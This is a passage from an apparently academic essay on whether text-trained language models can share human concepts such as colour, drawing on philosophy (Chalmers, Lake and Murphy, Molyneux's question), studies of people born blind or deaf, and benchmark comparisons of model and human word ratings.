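- **Space.** It could learn geometry, but Chalmers is inclined to think that part of our ordinary concept of space comes from perceiving it. He finds this a difficult question. Time may be easier, because a thinker able to observe its own thoughts would notice that some come after others.
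- **Perceptual "this" and "that".** It couldn't use these words for an object in view, though it could use them for a sentence it had received.

Chalmers explains the pattern by dividing human concepts into two tiers. Experiential concepts, such as those of colour, space and consciousness, get their content mainly from direct familiarity with experience. Structural concepts, such as those of logic, mathematics and causation, get their content mainly from their role in thinking. A pure thinker would have nearly all of the structural concepts and very few of the experiential ones.

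In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, the slides for the lecture on which the paper is based, Chalmers (2023) gives two examples of structural knowledge. People with red–green colour blindness lack the sensory concept of red but can still have a structural conception of it, knowing, for instance, that red is opposite green on a colour wheel. In the second example, a model that learns from many questions and answers about the New York subway, such as "How do I get from 8th Street to City Hall?", has reason to hypothesize that there are stations connected in a certain pattern and that certain names stand for them.

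On Chalmers's view, the second half of premise 6 could be true for "prime number" but is false for "red", at least if meaning requires full possession of a concept. Most everyday words fall between these two. Much of what people know about lemons concerns farming, trade and cooking, which text describes well, but they also know how a lemon tastes.

### Concepts made from perceptual traces

Concept empiricists, such as the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, hold that all our concepts have a sensory basis and deny that human thought has a layer of structure independent of the senses. On Barsalou's account, someone who sees, hears and drives cars stores traces of the brain activity involved. To think about a car later, the person partly re-enacts that activity, so the thought uses some of the same brain systems as seeing and driving. Prinz similarly treats a concept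 as a stored perceptual representation that can stand in for a thing in thought.

This theory has the advantage of explaining why thinking about a car prepares someone to recognise one, and it doesn't require the brain to translate what it perceives into a separate code. Its defenders have tried to extend it to abstract concepts. Barsalou suggested that a basic idea of truth could come from simulating the situation a sentence describes and finding that it matches what one perceives.

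If concept empiricism is right, all of the model's concepts, not just a few such as red, are made of something different from what human concepts are made of. The locked-in person still has the traces of past sensory experience and can presumably still re-enact them, so their thinking has changed much less than their situation.

Chalmers replies that few researchers accept the theory in this strong form. He thinks current evidence shows that both sensory and non-sensory representations are central to human thought, and that it strongly favours non-sensory ones for abstract subjects such as mathematics. He also notes that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis. If so, the theory describes what human concepts consist of, and showing that a different kind of representation can't have the same content would take a further argument. For example, a printed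 map and a list of coordinates are different kinds of representation, but both can give the location of the same village.

In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, Lake and Murphy make a more modest objection that is harder to answer. They argue that a word's meaning is essentially a pointer to a concept, and that the concept connects the word with the world through perception and action. This doesn't require every concept to consist of perceptual traces. If someone shouts "Watch out for the car!", you know from your concept of a car what to look for and that cars keep to the road, so you jump back onto the pavement.

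Some of Lake and Murphy's examples involve inferences that a model could learn from text. When Marjorie says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and then explains that Fred is her dog, her friend understands that someone has to feed Fred and let him out. Others require perception. At dinner, someone says, "That knife is dirty." The speaker has to recognise the knife and the dried food on it, and the listener has to work out which knife the speaker meant before bringing a clean one.

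Lake and Murphy wrote about earlier language models, and granted that these were fairly good at predicting which words people judge to be similar. Better models have weakened their criticisms of how such systems handle text, but not this one, because no improvement in a model's text would let it see the knife. The locked-in person can't see the knife either, but they still connect the word "knife" to a concept that would let them recognise one, so on Lake and Murphy's account the word still has its meaning for them.

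A defender of premise 6 could use Ball's distinction to reply that the ability to recognise knives is perhaps part of a person's conception of them and not part of the concept. Putnam couldn't recognise an elm, but his word "elm" still meant *elm*. Lake and Murphy, however, ask what people have in their heads that lets them use words as they do. By that standard, the model and the locked-in person have different meanings for "knife", even if both use the word to refer to knives.

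### The locked-in person's body

Other theories tie thinking to the whole body, and people with locked-in syndrome seem to be a counterexample, because they can think but can't move. Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015), in *Locked-in syndrome: a challenge for embodied cognitive science*, consider what three of these theories imply about the condition. According to the sensorimotor approach, perceiving depends on a grasp of how sensations change as one moves. According to extended cognition, tools and other parts of the environment can be parts of someone's thinking. Enactivism starts from the living body, which maintains itself and responds to its surroundings according to what they mean for it.

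Kyselo and Di Paolo conclude that enactivism is best placed to explain locked-in syndrome. Enactivists think embodiment consists in forms of agency that paralysis doesn't remove. They can therefore object that the locked-in person was never close to being a disembodied mind. The patient is still a living body that gets hungry, hears voices and can be in pain, while a language model has no life to maintain.

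This reply is weaker for the idealised locked-in person, who no longer feels anything, including hunger and pain. Their body still keeps itself alive, with help, so an enactivist has to say that the living body matters to thinking even when the person can't feel it.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* argues that intelligence doesn't require being alive. It treats survival as one difficult, long-term goal among many, and argues that a program in a digital environment could pursue others, such as earning money online. It accepts that physical intuition may require a body, but denies that intelligence requires physical intuition. But the program it describes acts and observes the results, which a model trained only to predict text doesn't do.

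This disagreement is mostly about which systems can think, and it has less bearing on whether two thinkers mean the same thing by a word. If a being without a body could think about prime numbers, it is hard to see why lacking a body would change which numbers it meant. The enactivist has a stronger case for words such as "hungry" and "tired", because they describe states of a living body.

### What remains when the text is the same

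Even if the locked-in person and the model gave the same reply to every prompt, the person would still have imagery, memories of experience and an unused ability to recognise red.

The person may use imagery to answer some questions, such as what shape a bicycle is or what colour a lemon is. But some people report having no visual imagery, and nobody concludes that their word "yellow" means something else. If the locked-in person lost their imagery but could still recognise yellow on seeing it, we would probably say they had kept the concept. Imagery therefore seems less important to having a sensory concept than the present-directed thesis might suggest.

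When a person and a model both describe the smell of their childhood kitchen, the person's answer is true and the model's is false, because only the person has a memory to describe. The words can still mean the same thing in both answers.

The missing experience need not affect any other answers. Chalmers suggests that if Mary were an ideal reasoner, leaving her room might not enable her to answer any new questions, though she might answer some questions faster. An ordinary Mary would probably find some questions about colour easier after seeing it. But the comparison assumes that the model and the person produce the same outputs, so the model must already have some other way to answer these questions as the person does.

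Someone who has lost their sight could show that they can still recognise red only if their sight returned, and their memory of colours might have faded by then. (People who gain sight after being blind from birth are a different case because they have no memories of colour.) Even if a model's replies matched the person's on every possible text prompt, that would give us no evidence about whether the model can recognise red too.

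If engineers attached a camera to the model, it would be in a similar position to Marianna, the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin's variation on Mary. Marianna leaves her colourless room for another that contains objects in arbitrary colours, but no bananas, pictures of the sky or other things whose colours she knows. Shown red, blue, green and yellow slides, she may not know which matches the sky. Similarly, the model would need further training to connect the camera's signals with "red". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Qualia* (2019) points out that Marianna can already imagine, remember and sort colours, which is a further problem for the view that Mary gains only these abilities.

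Ball notes that Marianna could work out the answer from physical measurements, and a model could do something similar with a digital image, which is a list of numbers. In a common format, the values 255, 0, 0 stand for bright red, as many web pages explain. A text-trained model that receives the numbers as text could therefore say that a photographed tomato is red without further training. But the locked-in person could also do this before regaining sight, by reading the same numbers. Sight would give the person a second way of applying the word "red" that doesn't depend on knowing the code.

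Chalmers finds it puzzling whether a text-trained model could have sensory concepts if it processed images written out as text. A model trained on images also receives them as numbers, so if it can have sensory concepts, it isn't obvious why a text-trained model that processes the same numbers as text could not. He considers three answers: neither model has sensory representations, experiences or concepts; both can have them; or only the image-trained model does, because images play a different role in it. He tentatively prefers the second, which means the text-trained model might in a way sense the images. But this would apply only when it receives such images, and ordinary sentences about tomatoes don't contain them.

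It may not matter whether the ability to recognise red came from seeing red. Alter argues in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience* that someone could know what it is like to see red without ever having experienced colour. The sailor's duplicate might be an example, since it would pick out a red buoy on first seeing one. If Alter is right, the text-trained model lacks a present ability, and its lack of past experience matters only because people normally gain that ability through experience.

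Those who count this capacity as part of the concept should say that the model has a different concept of red from the locked-in person's, or only part of the same one. Those who follow Ball can say that the two share the concept but differ in what they can do with it. There is much less to disagree about with a word such as "inflation", because nobody recognises inflation by how it looks, and an economist who lost all sensation could still study it from written reports.

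## Evidence from people born without a sense

How much someone can learn about red without seeing it is partly an empirical question. Mary is imaginary, but real people who have been blind or deaf since birth learn much of what they know about colours or sounds from other people's words. The philosopher John Locke expected such learning to produce misunderstandings. He argued that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but believe that "yellow" described their texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) begins with Locke's example and reports results that partly contradict and partly support his view.

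People born without a sense are the closest human counterparts to a text-trained model, but they are only a partial match. Someone born blind can still learn the size and shape of a cup by holding it. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) calls such properties "remappable", because people usually learn them by sight but can learn them through another sense. Colour is a better test, since no other sense detects it. Blind children also learn words through their bodies and from the people around them, whereas the model has only text. When a father puts a spoon in his blind daughter's hand and says "spoon", they are both attending to the same object, and she can tell that the word refers to it.

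Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* that people have access to far less linguistic data than large language models, and have more modest memories. Given these advantages, a model might still learn something from words that blind people fail to learn that way.

### What blind people know about how animals look

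Few people have explored a large animal by touch, so people learn what large animals look like mostly by seeing them or hearing about them. Kim and colleagues tested this knowledge in 20 adults blind from birth and in two groups of sighted adults, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. The participants ordered animals by size and height. They also sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind participants read the names in Braille.

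On average, the blind and sighted groups ranked the animals by size in nearly the same order, but individual blind people were less exact. Their rankings agreed with the online group's 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted people in the laboratory. For height, agreement was 30% and 62%. For example, both groups placed elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants placed bears above cows.

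To compare the piles, Kim and colleagues scored each pair of animals 1 if a participant put them in the same pile and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores within each group. Thirty animals make 435 pairs, so each group had 435 averages for each property. The table gives the correlation between the two groups' averages. Its last column measures how easily sighted people put each property into words, and is higher when they use fewer different words and agree more about which to use.

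| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The sighted participants consistently put the pig and the flamingo in a pink pile and the polar bear, the sheep and the swan in a white one. The blind participants made no such piles. The two groups agreed most about shape but still differed on some details. Both separated birds from sea animals and from four-legged land animals, but only the sighted participants separated gorillas, bears, pandas and sloths from pigs and sheep.

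*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports a similar pattern using a different method. Blind and sighted people silently acted out concepts and listed their features. The two groups shared much of their knowledge but again differed most on animals, for which blind people listed fewer perceptual features. For things people can handle, such as a banana, both groups were equally likely to produce a gesture.

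### Whether they learn by description or by inference

Kim and colleagues propose that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than learning it from sighted people's descriptions. They argue that if descriptions were the main source, blind people should do best on whatever is easiest to describe, but they did worst on colour, which was the easiest. Inference could explain this, because someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but not that they have red breasts. The proposal also fits how participants sorted animals by colour. Blind participants were more likely to put two animals in the same pile the more closely related they were (a correlation of 0.21), while the sighted group's piles had almost no relation to kinship (0.03).

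Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) object, in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, that a property can be easy to describe and still go unmentioned. They counted the colour words used to describe the 30 animals in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the animals, the most frequent colour was not the animal's usual one. For example, "white elephant" was more frequent than "gray elephant". Only 25% of the colour descriptions gave the animal's usual colour. Speakers tend to leave out what their listeners can see or already know, so a blind listener who relied entirely on descriptions would also be confused about colour.

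Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan make a broader objection in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019). They used programs that learn a vector for each word by predicting the words around it, and have no mechanism for reasoning from kinds to features. The distances between the animals' vectors correlated with how both blind and sighted people had sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour. The vectors contained much less about colour than about shape, and blind people also know less about colour. The vectors also reflected which animals are related. This matters because both replies raise the question of how, under the inference theory, blind people learn that a robin is a bird in the first place. They probably learn it through language.

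The replies make it hard to separate inference from learning through words, but they don't refute the claim that blind people infer. Lewis and colleagues say that everyone doubtless does. The replies also show that a learner with no senses can acquire some of what blind people know about appearance. How much is less certain, because these programs matched people's judgements only partially. In an earlier study of verbs such as "twinkle" and "flare", blind and sighted people's similarity judgements correlated at 0.90. The programs' correlation was 0.63 with the blind participants and 0.59 with the sighted ones.

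### Understanding colour without knowing every colour

Knowing which colour a thing has is different from knowing what sort of property colour is, so blind people's ignorance about flamingos need not mean that Locke was right about colour in general. Kim, Bedny and two colleagues tested both kinds of knowledge in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). According to Hauptman and colleagues' summary, all of the sighted participants said that carrots are orange, but only about half of the blind participants did. Yet the two groups had similar intuitions about how colour varies. Both thought that two pieces of paper were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, which makes sense because paper is usually pale so that ink shows up on it, while a car runs equally well in any colour.

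The researchers also asked about objects they had invented, so that nobody could rely on remembered facts. *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes two of them, a spiky green gem the size of a hand and a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb. Blind and sighted participants judged how likely another gem or gadget of the same kind was to be the same colour, and the two groups' answers matched. Locke's imagined learner, who thinks "yellow" is a texture, would have no reason to give the same answers.

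Blind people also know a lot about how colours are related. *Consensus Paper* (2023), a joint review of research on abstract concepts, reports that they know red is closer to orange than to green, and that people think of colours as arranged in a circle. Hauptman and colleagues add that these judgements vary more among blind people than among sighted people, although the two groups' averages are similar.

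In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, though to a lesser extent than sighted people did. Language can apparently convey this association between colour and weight, and seeing colours seems to strengthen it.

People can know a fact about colour without using it. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study of common objects, in which blind and sighted people's similarity judgements had correlations above 0.88. But blind people were less likely to take colour into account, even those who could correctly report that bananas are yellow. This is a difference in inferential role, since "yellow" plays a smaller part in how these people think about bananas. It is a difference of habit, though, and the habit makes sense because someone who can't see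 colours gains little from grouping fruit by them.

### Animal words and light words in the brain

Hauptman and colleagues found that adults blind from birth and sighted adults gave similar ratings when comparing the meanings of verbs describing light. In a brain scanner, 21 blind and 22 sighted participants heard pairs of words, such as "the robin, the owl" or "to sparkle, to glow", and rated how similar the two meanings were from 1 to 4. The correlation between the groups' average ratings was 0.85 for verbs describing light, about the same as for verbs describing sounds and actions (0.88). It was 0.70 for animals, which people can also hear and sometimes touch. If sight were essential to visual concepts, the groups should have disagreed most about words for things that only sight can detect, such as the verbs describing light.

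Hauptman and colleagues suggest that this is because verbs for light differ mainly in how intense the light is and how regularly it comes and goes, which a few sentences can convey, whereas the shapes and colours of birds differ in many ways that follow no obvious rule. They also suspect that part of the gap comes from the sighted participants' limited knowledge of birds, since most of them lived in Baltimore and the average American city-dweller knows little about sparrows and finches besides what they look like.

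Blind participants agreed with one another less than sighted participants did, which the averages don't show. The researchers also excluded one blind person whose ratings differed greatly from the rest of the group's. Excluding outliers is a common precaution against people who misunderstand a task, but in a study of whether blind people's concepts vary, it slightly favours the conclusion that they don't.

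The scans showed similar patterns in the two groups. Part of the precuneus, a region near the back of the brain between the two halves, responded more to animals than to places in both blind and sighted people. A region on the left side, in and around the middle temporal gyrus, responded strongly to verbs in both groups, including verbs for light. Hauptman and colleagues then trained a program to tell from activity in this region whether someone was hearing about light, sounds, hand actions or mouth actions, and tested it on new words. It did better than chance, and equally well for both groups.

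Activity in the same place doesn't prove that the content is the same. Hauptman and colleagues acknowledge that the region near the middle temporal gyrus might hold information from language in blind people and information about visual movement in sighted people. They consider this unlikely because they know of no positive evidence for it. They also compared which kinds of verb the program tended to confuse, and the two groups' errors correlated at 0.55. This tests whether the groups have the same geometry, but only coarsely, because it covers just four kinds of verb.

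Colour knowledge gives clearer evidence of a difference. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues studied how the brain stores knowledge of the colours of fruit and vegetables. In both blind and sighted people, a part of the left temporal lobe that doesn't specialise in vision responded in similar ways to foods of similar colours. In sighted people, a region involved in seeing colour also did. They concluded that sighted people have two kinds of colour knowledge, one derived from language and one from the senses, while people born blind have only the first.

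The visual region may contribute to sighted people's thinking, not just be active during it. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025) notes that in the classic cases of people who lost their knowledge of objects' colours, this region was damaged. But the damage also extended to other areas, so these cases don't show that damage to the visual region alone caused the loss.

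Hauptman and colleagues discuss a theory that would explain this pattern. It divides a concept into an abstract core, which people share whichever senses they have, and a procedure for identifying examples, which depends on what a person has perceived. The division resembles Marconi's distinction between relating words to one another and applying them to things. Hauptman and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't explain why sighted people use visual brain regions when thinking about the colours of objects but not when thinking about animals or sparkling lights.

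In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier study of blind people's brain responses. Responses to things blind people can't perceive, such as rainbows, differed both from responses to abstract ideas, such as freedom, and from responses to things they can perceive, such as rain. This suggests that a blind person's concept of a rainbow is neither the same as a sighted person's nor an ordinary abstract concept.

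### Deaf people and sounds, and the other senses

There is less research on what deaf people know about sounds. Campbell and colleagues describe a study by Karen Emmorey and her co-authors, who presented sounds as vibrations to deaf native signers of American Sign Language. The participants described 95% of the sounds and answered "I don't know" to the rest. They used signs for qualities such as loudness, named what might have made the sound, or depicted the sound with the shape and movement of their hands.

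The participants could feel the vibrations, so this impressive result is better seen as an example of one sense standing in for another. It isn't evidence that people can learn about sound from language alone. A high rate of descriptions also doesn't show that they were accurate.

Blind people's associations with words show a similar use of the remaining senses. For *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) gave 100 nouns to 17 Dutch speakers who had lost their sight early in life and 17 sighted ones. The participants rated from 0 to 5 how much people experience each thing by seeing, hearing, touching, tasting, smelling and sensing it within the body. The two groups' ratings for sight didn't differ, but the blind participants rated touch higher for musical instruments, food and every other category except animals. Speed and colleagues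 also mention a study in which people who had been deaf from an early age gave higher ratings than hearing people for every sense except hearing.

The equal ratings for sight are less surprising given that Speed and colleagues asked how "people" experience each thing, not how the participants did. They chose this wording because they expected blind people to answer 0 for sight if asked about their own experience. A blind person who knows that others experience butterflies mainly by sight could give the right answer without having any visual associations. Some participants had also not been blind from birth, including one who lost her sight at five and two who lost theirs at two and a half. The higher ratings for touch are more informative, since they suggest that people who lack a sense build their concepts partly from the senses they have. A text-trained model has no senses to use in this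 way.

### First words

Adults have had decades to pick up facts about sight, so children are a better guide to how the learning starts. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's *Language and Experience* (1985) describes Kelli, a girl born blind who used words such as "look" and "see" freely by the age of three. When told to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. When told to touch something but not look at it, she tapped it, and when then told to look, she explored it with her hands. For her own actions, "look" meant something like "find out by touch", but she also understood that sighted people look with their eyes and that ideas don't have colours.

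Kelli had adapted the word to the senses she had. Its core meaning, finding out about something by directing attention to it, was the same for her as for other children, though she did this in a different way. Her case illustrates how someone can share a concept without having the usual experience, but it depends on her having another way to explore the world.

Kelli was one child, and later research shows that blind toddlers still find such words harder to learn. Campbell and colleagues compared 36 blind children, aged 14 to 57 months, with 72 sighted children who knew the same number of words. Parents reported which words their children said. The odds of saying visual words such as "blue", "see" and "dark" were about seven times as high for sighted children as for blind children. The two groups didn't differ significantly on words for sounds, such as "moo", or on abstract words, such as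 "tomorrow". Some blind children were nevertheless using colour words at 16 months.

Parents may have missed some words because they assumed a blind child couldn't be saying "blue". Campbell and colleagues checked parents' reports against other measures of children's language and found no sign that the reports were less reliable for blind children, but they couldn't rule out a bias for visual words. They also point out that children may first learn the words most useful to them, so saying fewer visual words isn't necessarily a deficit.

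The evidence about deaf children is harder to interpret. Among 108 deaf children learning ASL, the odds of producing a sign for something visual were about six times the odds of producing a sign related to hearing. But the list contained only six signs related to hearing, including those for "radio" and "hearing aid", and the study had no comparison group of hearing children learning the same signs. Some deaf children produced the sign for "hear" at 18 months.

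Helen Keller is the most famous example of someone who learned about sights and sounds through language, but she is weaker evidence than Kelli because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Some children already know colour words by that age. Her teacher also spelled words into her hand while she touched the things they named, so she never learned from language alone. Hauptman and colleagues quote her 1908 complaint that critics thought deafblind people had "no moral right to talk about beauty". People now make much the same objection to language models, though Keller could reply that she felt the sun herself.

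### Molyneux's question

In 1688, the Irish writer William Molyneux sent Locke a question about a man born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? Molyneux and Locke both thought he could not. The question is about whether knowledge gained through one sense is immediately available to another.

Richard Held and colleagues tested this with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011). All five had been blind from birth and had had surgery within the previous two days. Each patient examined an object that looked like a toy building block, then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they used touch both times, and 92% when they used sight both times. But when they felt the object first and then had to recognise it by sight, they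 were right only 58% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Some patients took the test again later and did much better, in one case within a week.

The high score for sight alone shows that the patients could see the objects well enough to tell them apart, but matching two similar images may not require seeing shapes as a practised viewer does. Some of the failure could therefore come from inexperienced vision rather than a missing link between sight and touch. The quick improvement suggests that the patients didn't have to learn about shape all over again.

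The patients couldn't immediately connect touch with sight, even though both senses give direct information about shape. Words have much less in common with sight, which is another reason to expect that a text-trained model would need more training before it could use input from a camera.

However, the result is poor evidence that the patients' words changed their meaning. If a patient had talked about cubes before the operation, few people would say that the word "cube" changed its meaning a week later, when the patient learned to recognise cubes by sight. A defender of premise 6 can therefore argue that learning to apply a word through a new sense needn't change the concept. The argument is weaker for "red", because the patients could already recognise cubes by touch, while nobody can recognise red without seeing it or using an instrument.

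### What follows for a system with no senses

People born without a sense can still learn parts of the concepts that depend on it, mostly relations and explanations, such as which colours are alike, how glowing differs from flashing, and why paper is more uniform in colour than cars are. Their knowledge is less secure for facts they can't work out from anything else and for fine distinctions of shape and size. They can't recognise things by the missing sense, and the Molyneux experiment suggests that they don't gain this ability as soon as they gain the sense. Chalmers's division between structural and experiential concepts therefore seems to fall within the concept of colour, since blind people can learn much of its structure.

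If never having seen light were enough to prevent a language model from meaning anything by "sparkle", the same would be true of Hauptman and colleagues' blind participants, whose judgements about such words matched those of sighted people. Yet a blind pedestrian who asks whether the traffic light is red is plainly asking about the colour of the light. A critic who denies that the model can mean anything by "sparkle" therefore has to identify some further difference between the model and a blind person.

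People born blind differ from a model trained on text in many ways. They can think, they intend to use words as others do, and they have learned most of their vocabulary by dealing with things. Their other senses may also help them understand visual words. A person who has heard loud and faint sounds, or steady and intermittent ones, can compare them to lights that glow or flash, and a person who has handled objects knows what it is for a surface to have a property.

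These studies can't show that a learner could do without all such help at once, because a learner might manage without any one source of it but fail without all of them. Nobody has grown up with text as their only source of information, so no study of people can test this. The word vectors that Lewis and colleagues tested provide limited evidence, because they show that text alone contains some of the structure that blind people know. They don't show whether a learner that has only this structure understands it as a blind person does.

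Language models need not have the same gaps in their knowledge as blind people. Many blind people are unsure what colour a carrot is because the people around them seldom mention it, but a model's training text can include encyclopedias, cookery books and children's stories that do. A model could therefore know more facts about colour than someone born blind and still have less to connect them to.

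## Where text-trained models' concepts match human ones and where they differ

Researchers can ask a language model the questions about colours, smells and movements that psychologists ask people, and compare the answers. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if nobody can measure a difference between the concepts of a text-only learner and those of a learner with senses, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to those concepts. For the three cases, the comparisons mainly concern premise 3, which stipulates that the model writes what the locked-in person would write. They indicate how close real models come to this and on which subjects they fall short.

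### Early tests of colours, directions and letters

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and co-authors compared distances between text-trained models' vectors for colour words with distances in CIELAB, a colour space in which colours that look alike lie close together. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites the result as evidence that models can recover some of the structure of perceived colour from text alone.

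Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether models could connect such a structure to something outside ordinary prose. They showed GPT-2 and GPT-3 a few grids, drawn in text characters, that illustrated a word such as "left", and then tested the models on related words such as "right". They did the same for colours, written as numerical codes. The smaller models struggled, but the largest could apply several words it had seen no examples of. This suggests that if the model with a newly attached camera already has the structure of a domain, it may need only a few examples to apply the rest of the domain's words.

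Raja Marjieh and co-authors (2024) asked GPT models to judge how similar sensations were from text descriptions in six domains: colour, taste, pitch, loudness, consonants and timbre. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, showed no advantage specific to colour.

*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) presents the H-Test, a set of ten tasks about how writing looks or sounds, designed to find something that text-trained models couldn't learn. In one task, a model received 50 sentences sorted into two groups, only one of which had stray capital letters, and had to sort 200 new sentences without being told the rule. Other tasks involved rhymes, palindromes and final punctuation. Six models averaged between 44.8% and 60.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models from the same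 families did little better, and asking for step-by-step reasoning usually made the answers worse.

Lee and Lim compared the models to Mary in her black-and-white room and called these properties a blind spot of learning from text. But GPT-4 at first scored over 80%. They couldn't reproduce that score a few weeks later, though the newer GPT-4o then scored about as high as GPT-4 first had. Lee and Lim couldn't explain the improvement. Both models had also learned from images, so it might have come from the images or from the models being better in general.

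Most of the tasks don't seem to need sight or hearing. Capital letters and full stops are part of the text, and a blind person reading Braille could sort the sentences. Models have a different difficulty because they receive text as tokens, and the token for "wow" doesn't show which letters it contains. Tokenization can't explain the failures on final punctuation, since a full stop is often a token of its own. On those tasks, the models seem to have had trouble working out an unstated rule from examples, which isn't a sensory limitation.

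### Rating words for sight, smell and movement

The most detailed comparison is by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 English words and compared the results with two published collections of human ratings, the Glasgow Norms (829 people) and the Lancaster Norms (3,500 people). The ratings covered 18 features in three groups:

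- Seven non-sensorimotor features, such as how good or bad a thing is, how exciting it is and how easily one can imagine it.
- Six sensory features: how much people experience the thing by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.
- Five motor features: how much people experience it through actions of the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the torso, and the rest of the head.

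Xu and colleagues gave the models instructions that closely followed those for the human raters. The one important change was to ask how much "human beings", rather than "you", experience a flower by smelling, because the models kept replying to the original wording that they had no body.

The researchers first averaged the ratings for each word and calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 if the model and the people put the words in the same order. The correlations were above 0.5 on most of the non-sensorimotor features. Ratings of how good or bad things are had correlations of 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. The correlations were significantly lower for the sensory and motor features.

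An average doesn't show how much people disagree, so Xu and colleagues also tested, for each feature, whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features for which they found no credible evidence of lower agreement.

| Group of features | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
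|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

This standard is fairly lenient, because a model trained on text by millions of writers may give something like an average opinion, and an average usually matches one person's opinion better than another person's does. Even so, neither text-only model met the standard on any sensory or motor feature.

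Finally, they compared the geometry of the ratings by treating each word's ratings within a group as a point in space and measuring the distances between words. For example, suppose pasta is rated 4.5 for taste and 3 for smell, noodles 4.5 and 2.5, and roses 0.5 and 4.5. The distance from pasta to noodles is then 0.5, while the distance to roses is √(4² + 1.5²), or about 4.3. Overall, the models' distances matched people's best for the non-sensorimotor group, less well for the sensory group and worst for the motor group, but the size of each drop varied by model. For the two GPT models, the match was only slightly worse for the sensory group and far worse for the motor group. For Google's models, it was already much worse for the sensory group and fell no further for the motor group.

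Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement is hardest. One is that people describe movements less often than sights. Someone who writes "I ate an apple" rarely mentions the arm that lifted it or the jaw that chewed it. The other is that concepts of action depend more on having a body. They point out that damage to the motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words, but this finding about people doesn't show that a learner without a motor cortex couldn't work out which actions use the hand.

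Qiu (2025) is more favourable, concluding that human-like concepts can emerge purely from predicting language. Models' representations capture people's judgements and align with patterns of brain activity. The two conclusions are easier to reconcile if models' concepts can be more human-like for some features than for others, as they clearly are in Xu and colleagues' results.

### Whether learning from images helps

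GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, so Xu and colleagues compared each with its text-only predecessor. They first measured how closely people's ratings of each feature correlated with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine, 0.62 for how concrete it is, and about 0.01 for taste. They then checked whether the newer models had improved most on the features most closely correlated with sight.

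They had, and this relation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. On concreteness, for instance, the correlation with people rose from 0.71 for GPT-3.5 to 0.93 for GPT-4. On excitement it stayed at 0.64, although there was plenty of room to improve. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) take this as support for the view that sight enriches what people know from language.

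In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found almost no benefit from training on images. They tested 30 models on two tasks, though not every model did both. The larger task has 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a sight, sound, texture, taste or smell. One asks which fruit has the roughest skin, and another asks which way the opening of a 7 faces after it turns 45 degrees. Several of the models came in pairs, each made up of a text-only model and a version of it that developers had trained further on images.

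| Text-only model | Score | Image-trained model built on it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.00% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.32% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.89% |

All four pairs improved, by an average of 2.32 percentage points, so the images may have helped a little, but going from 7 to 72 billion parameters helped far more. The best model of any kind, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, while a group of seven graduate students scored 86%.

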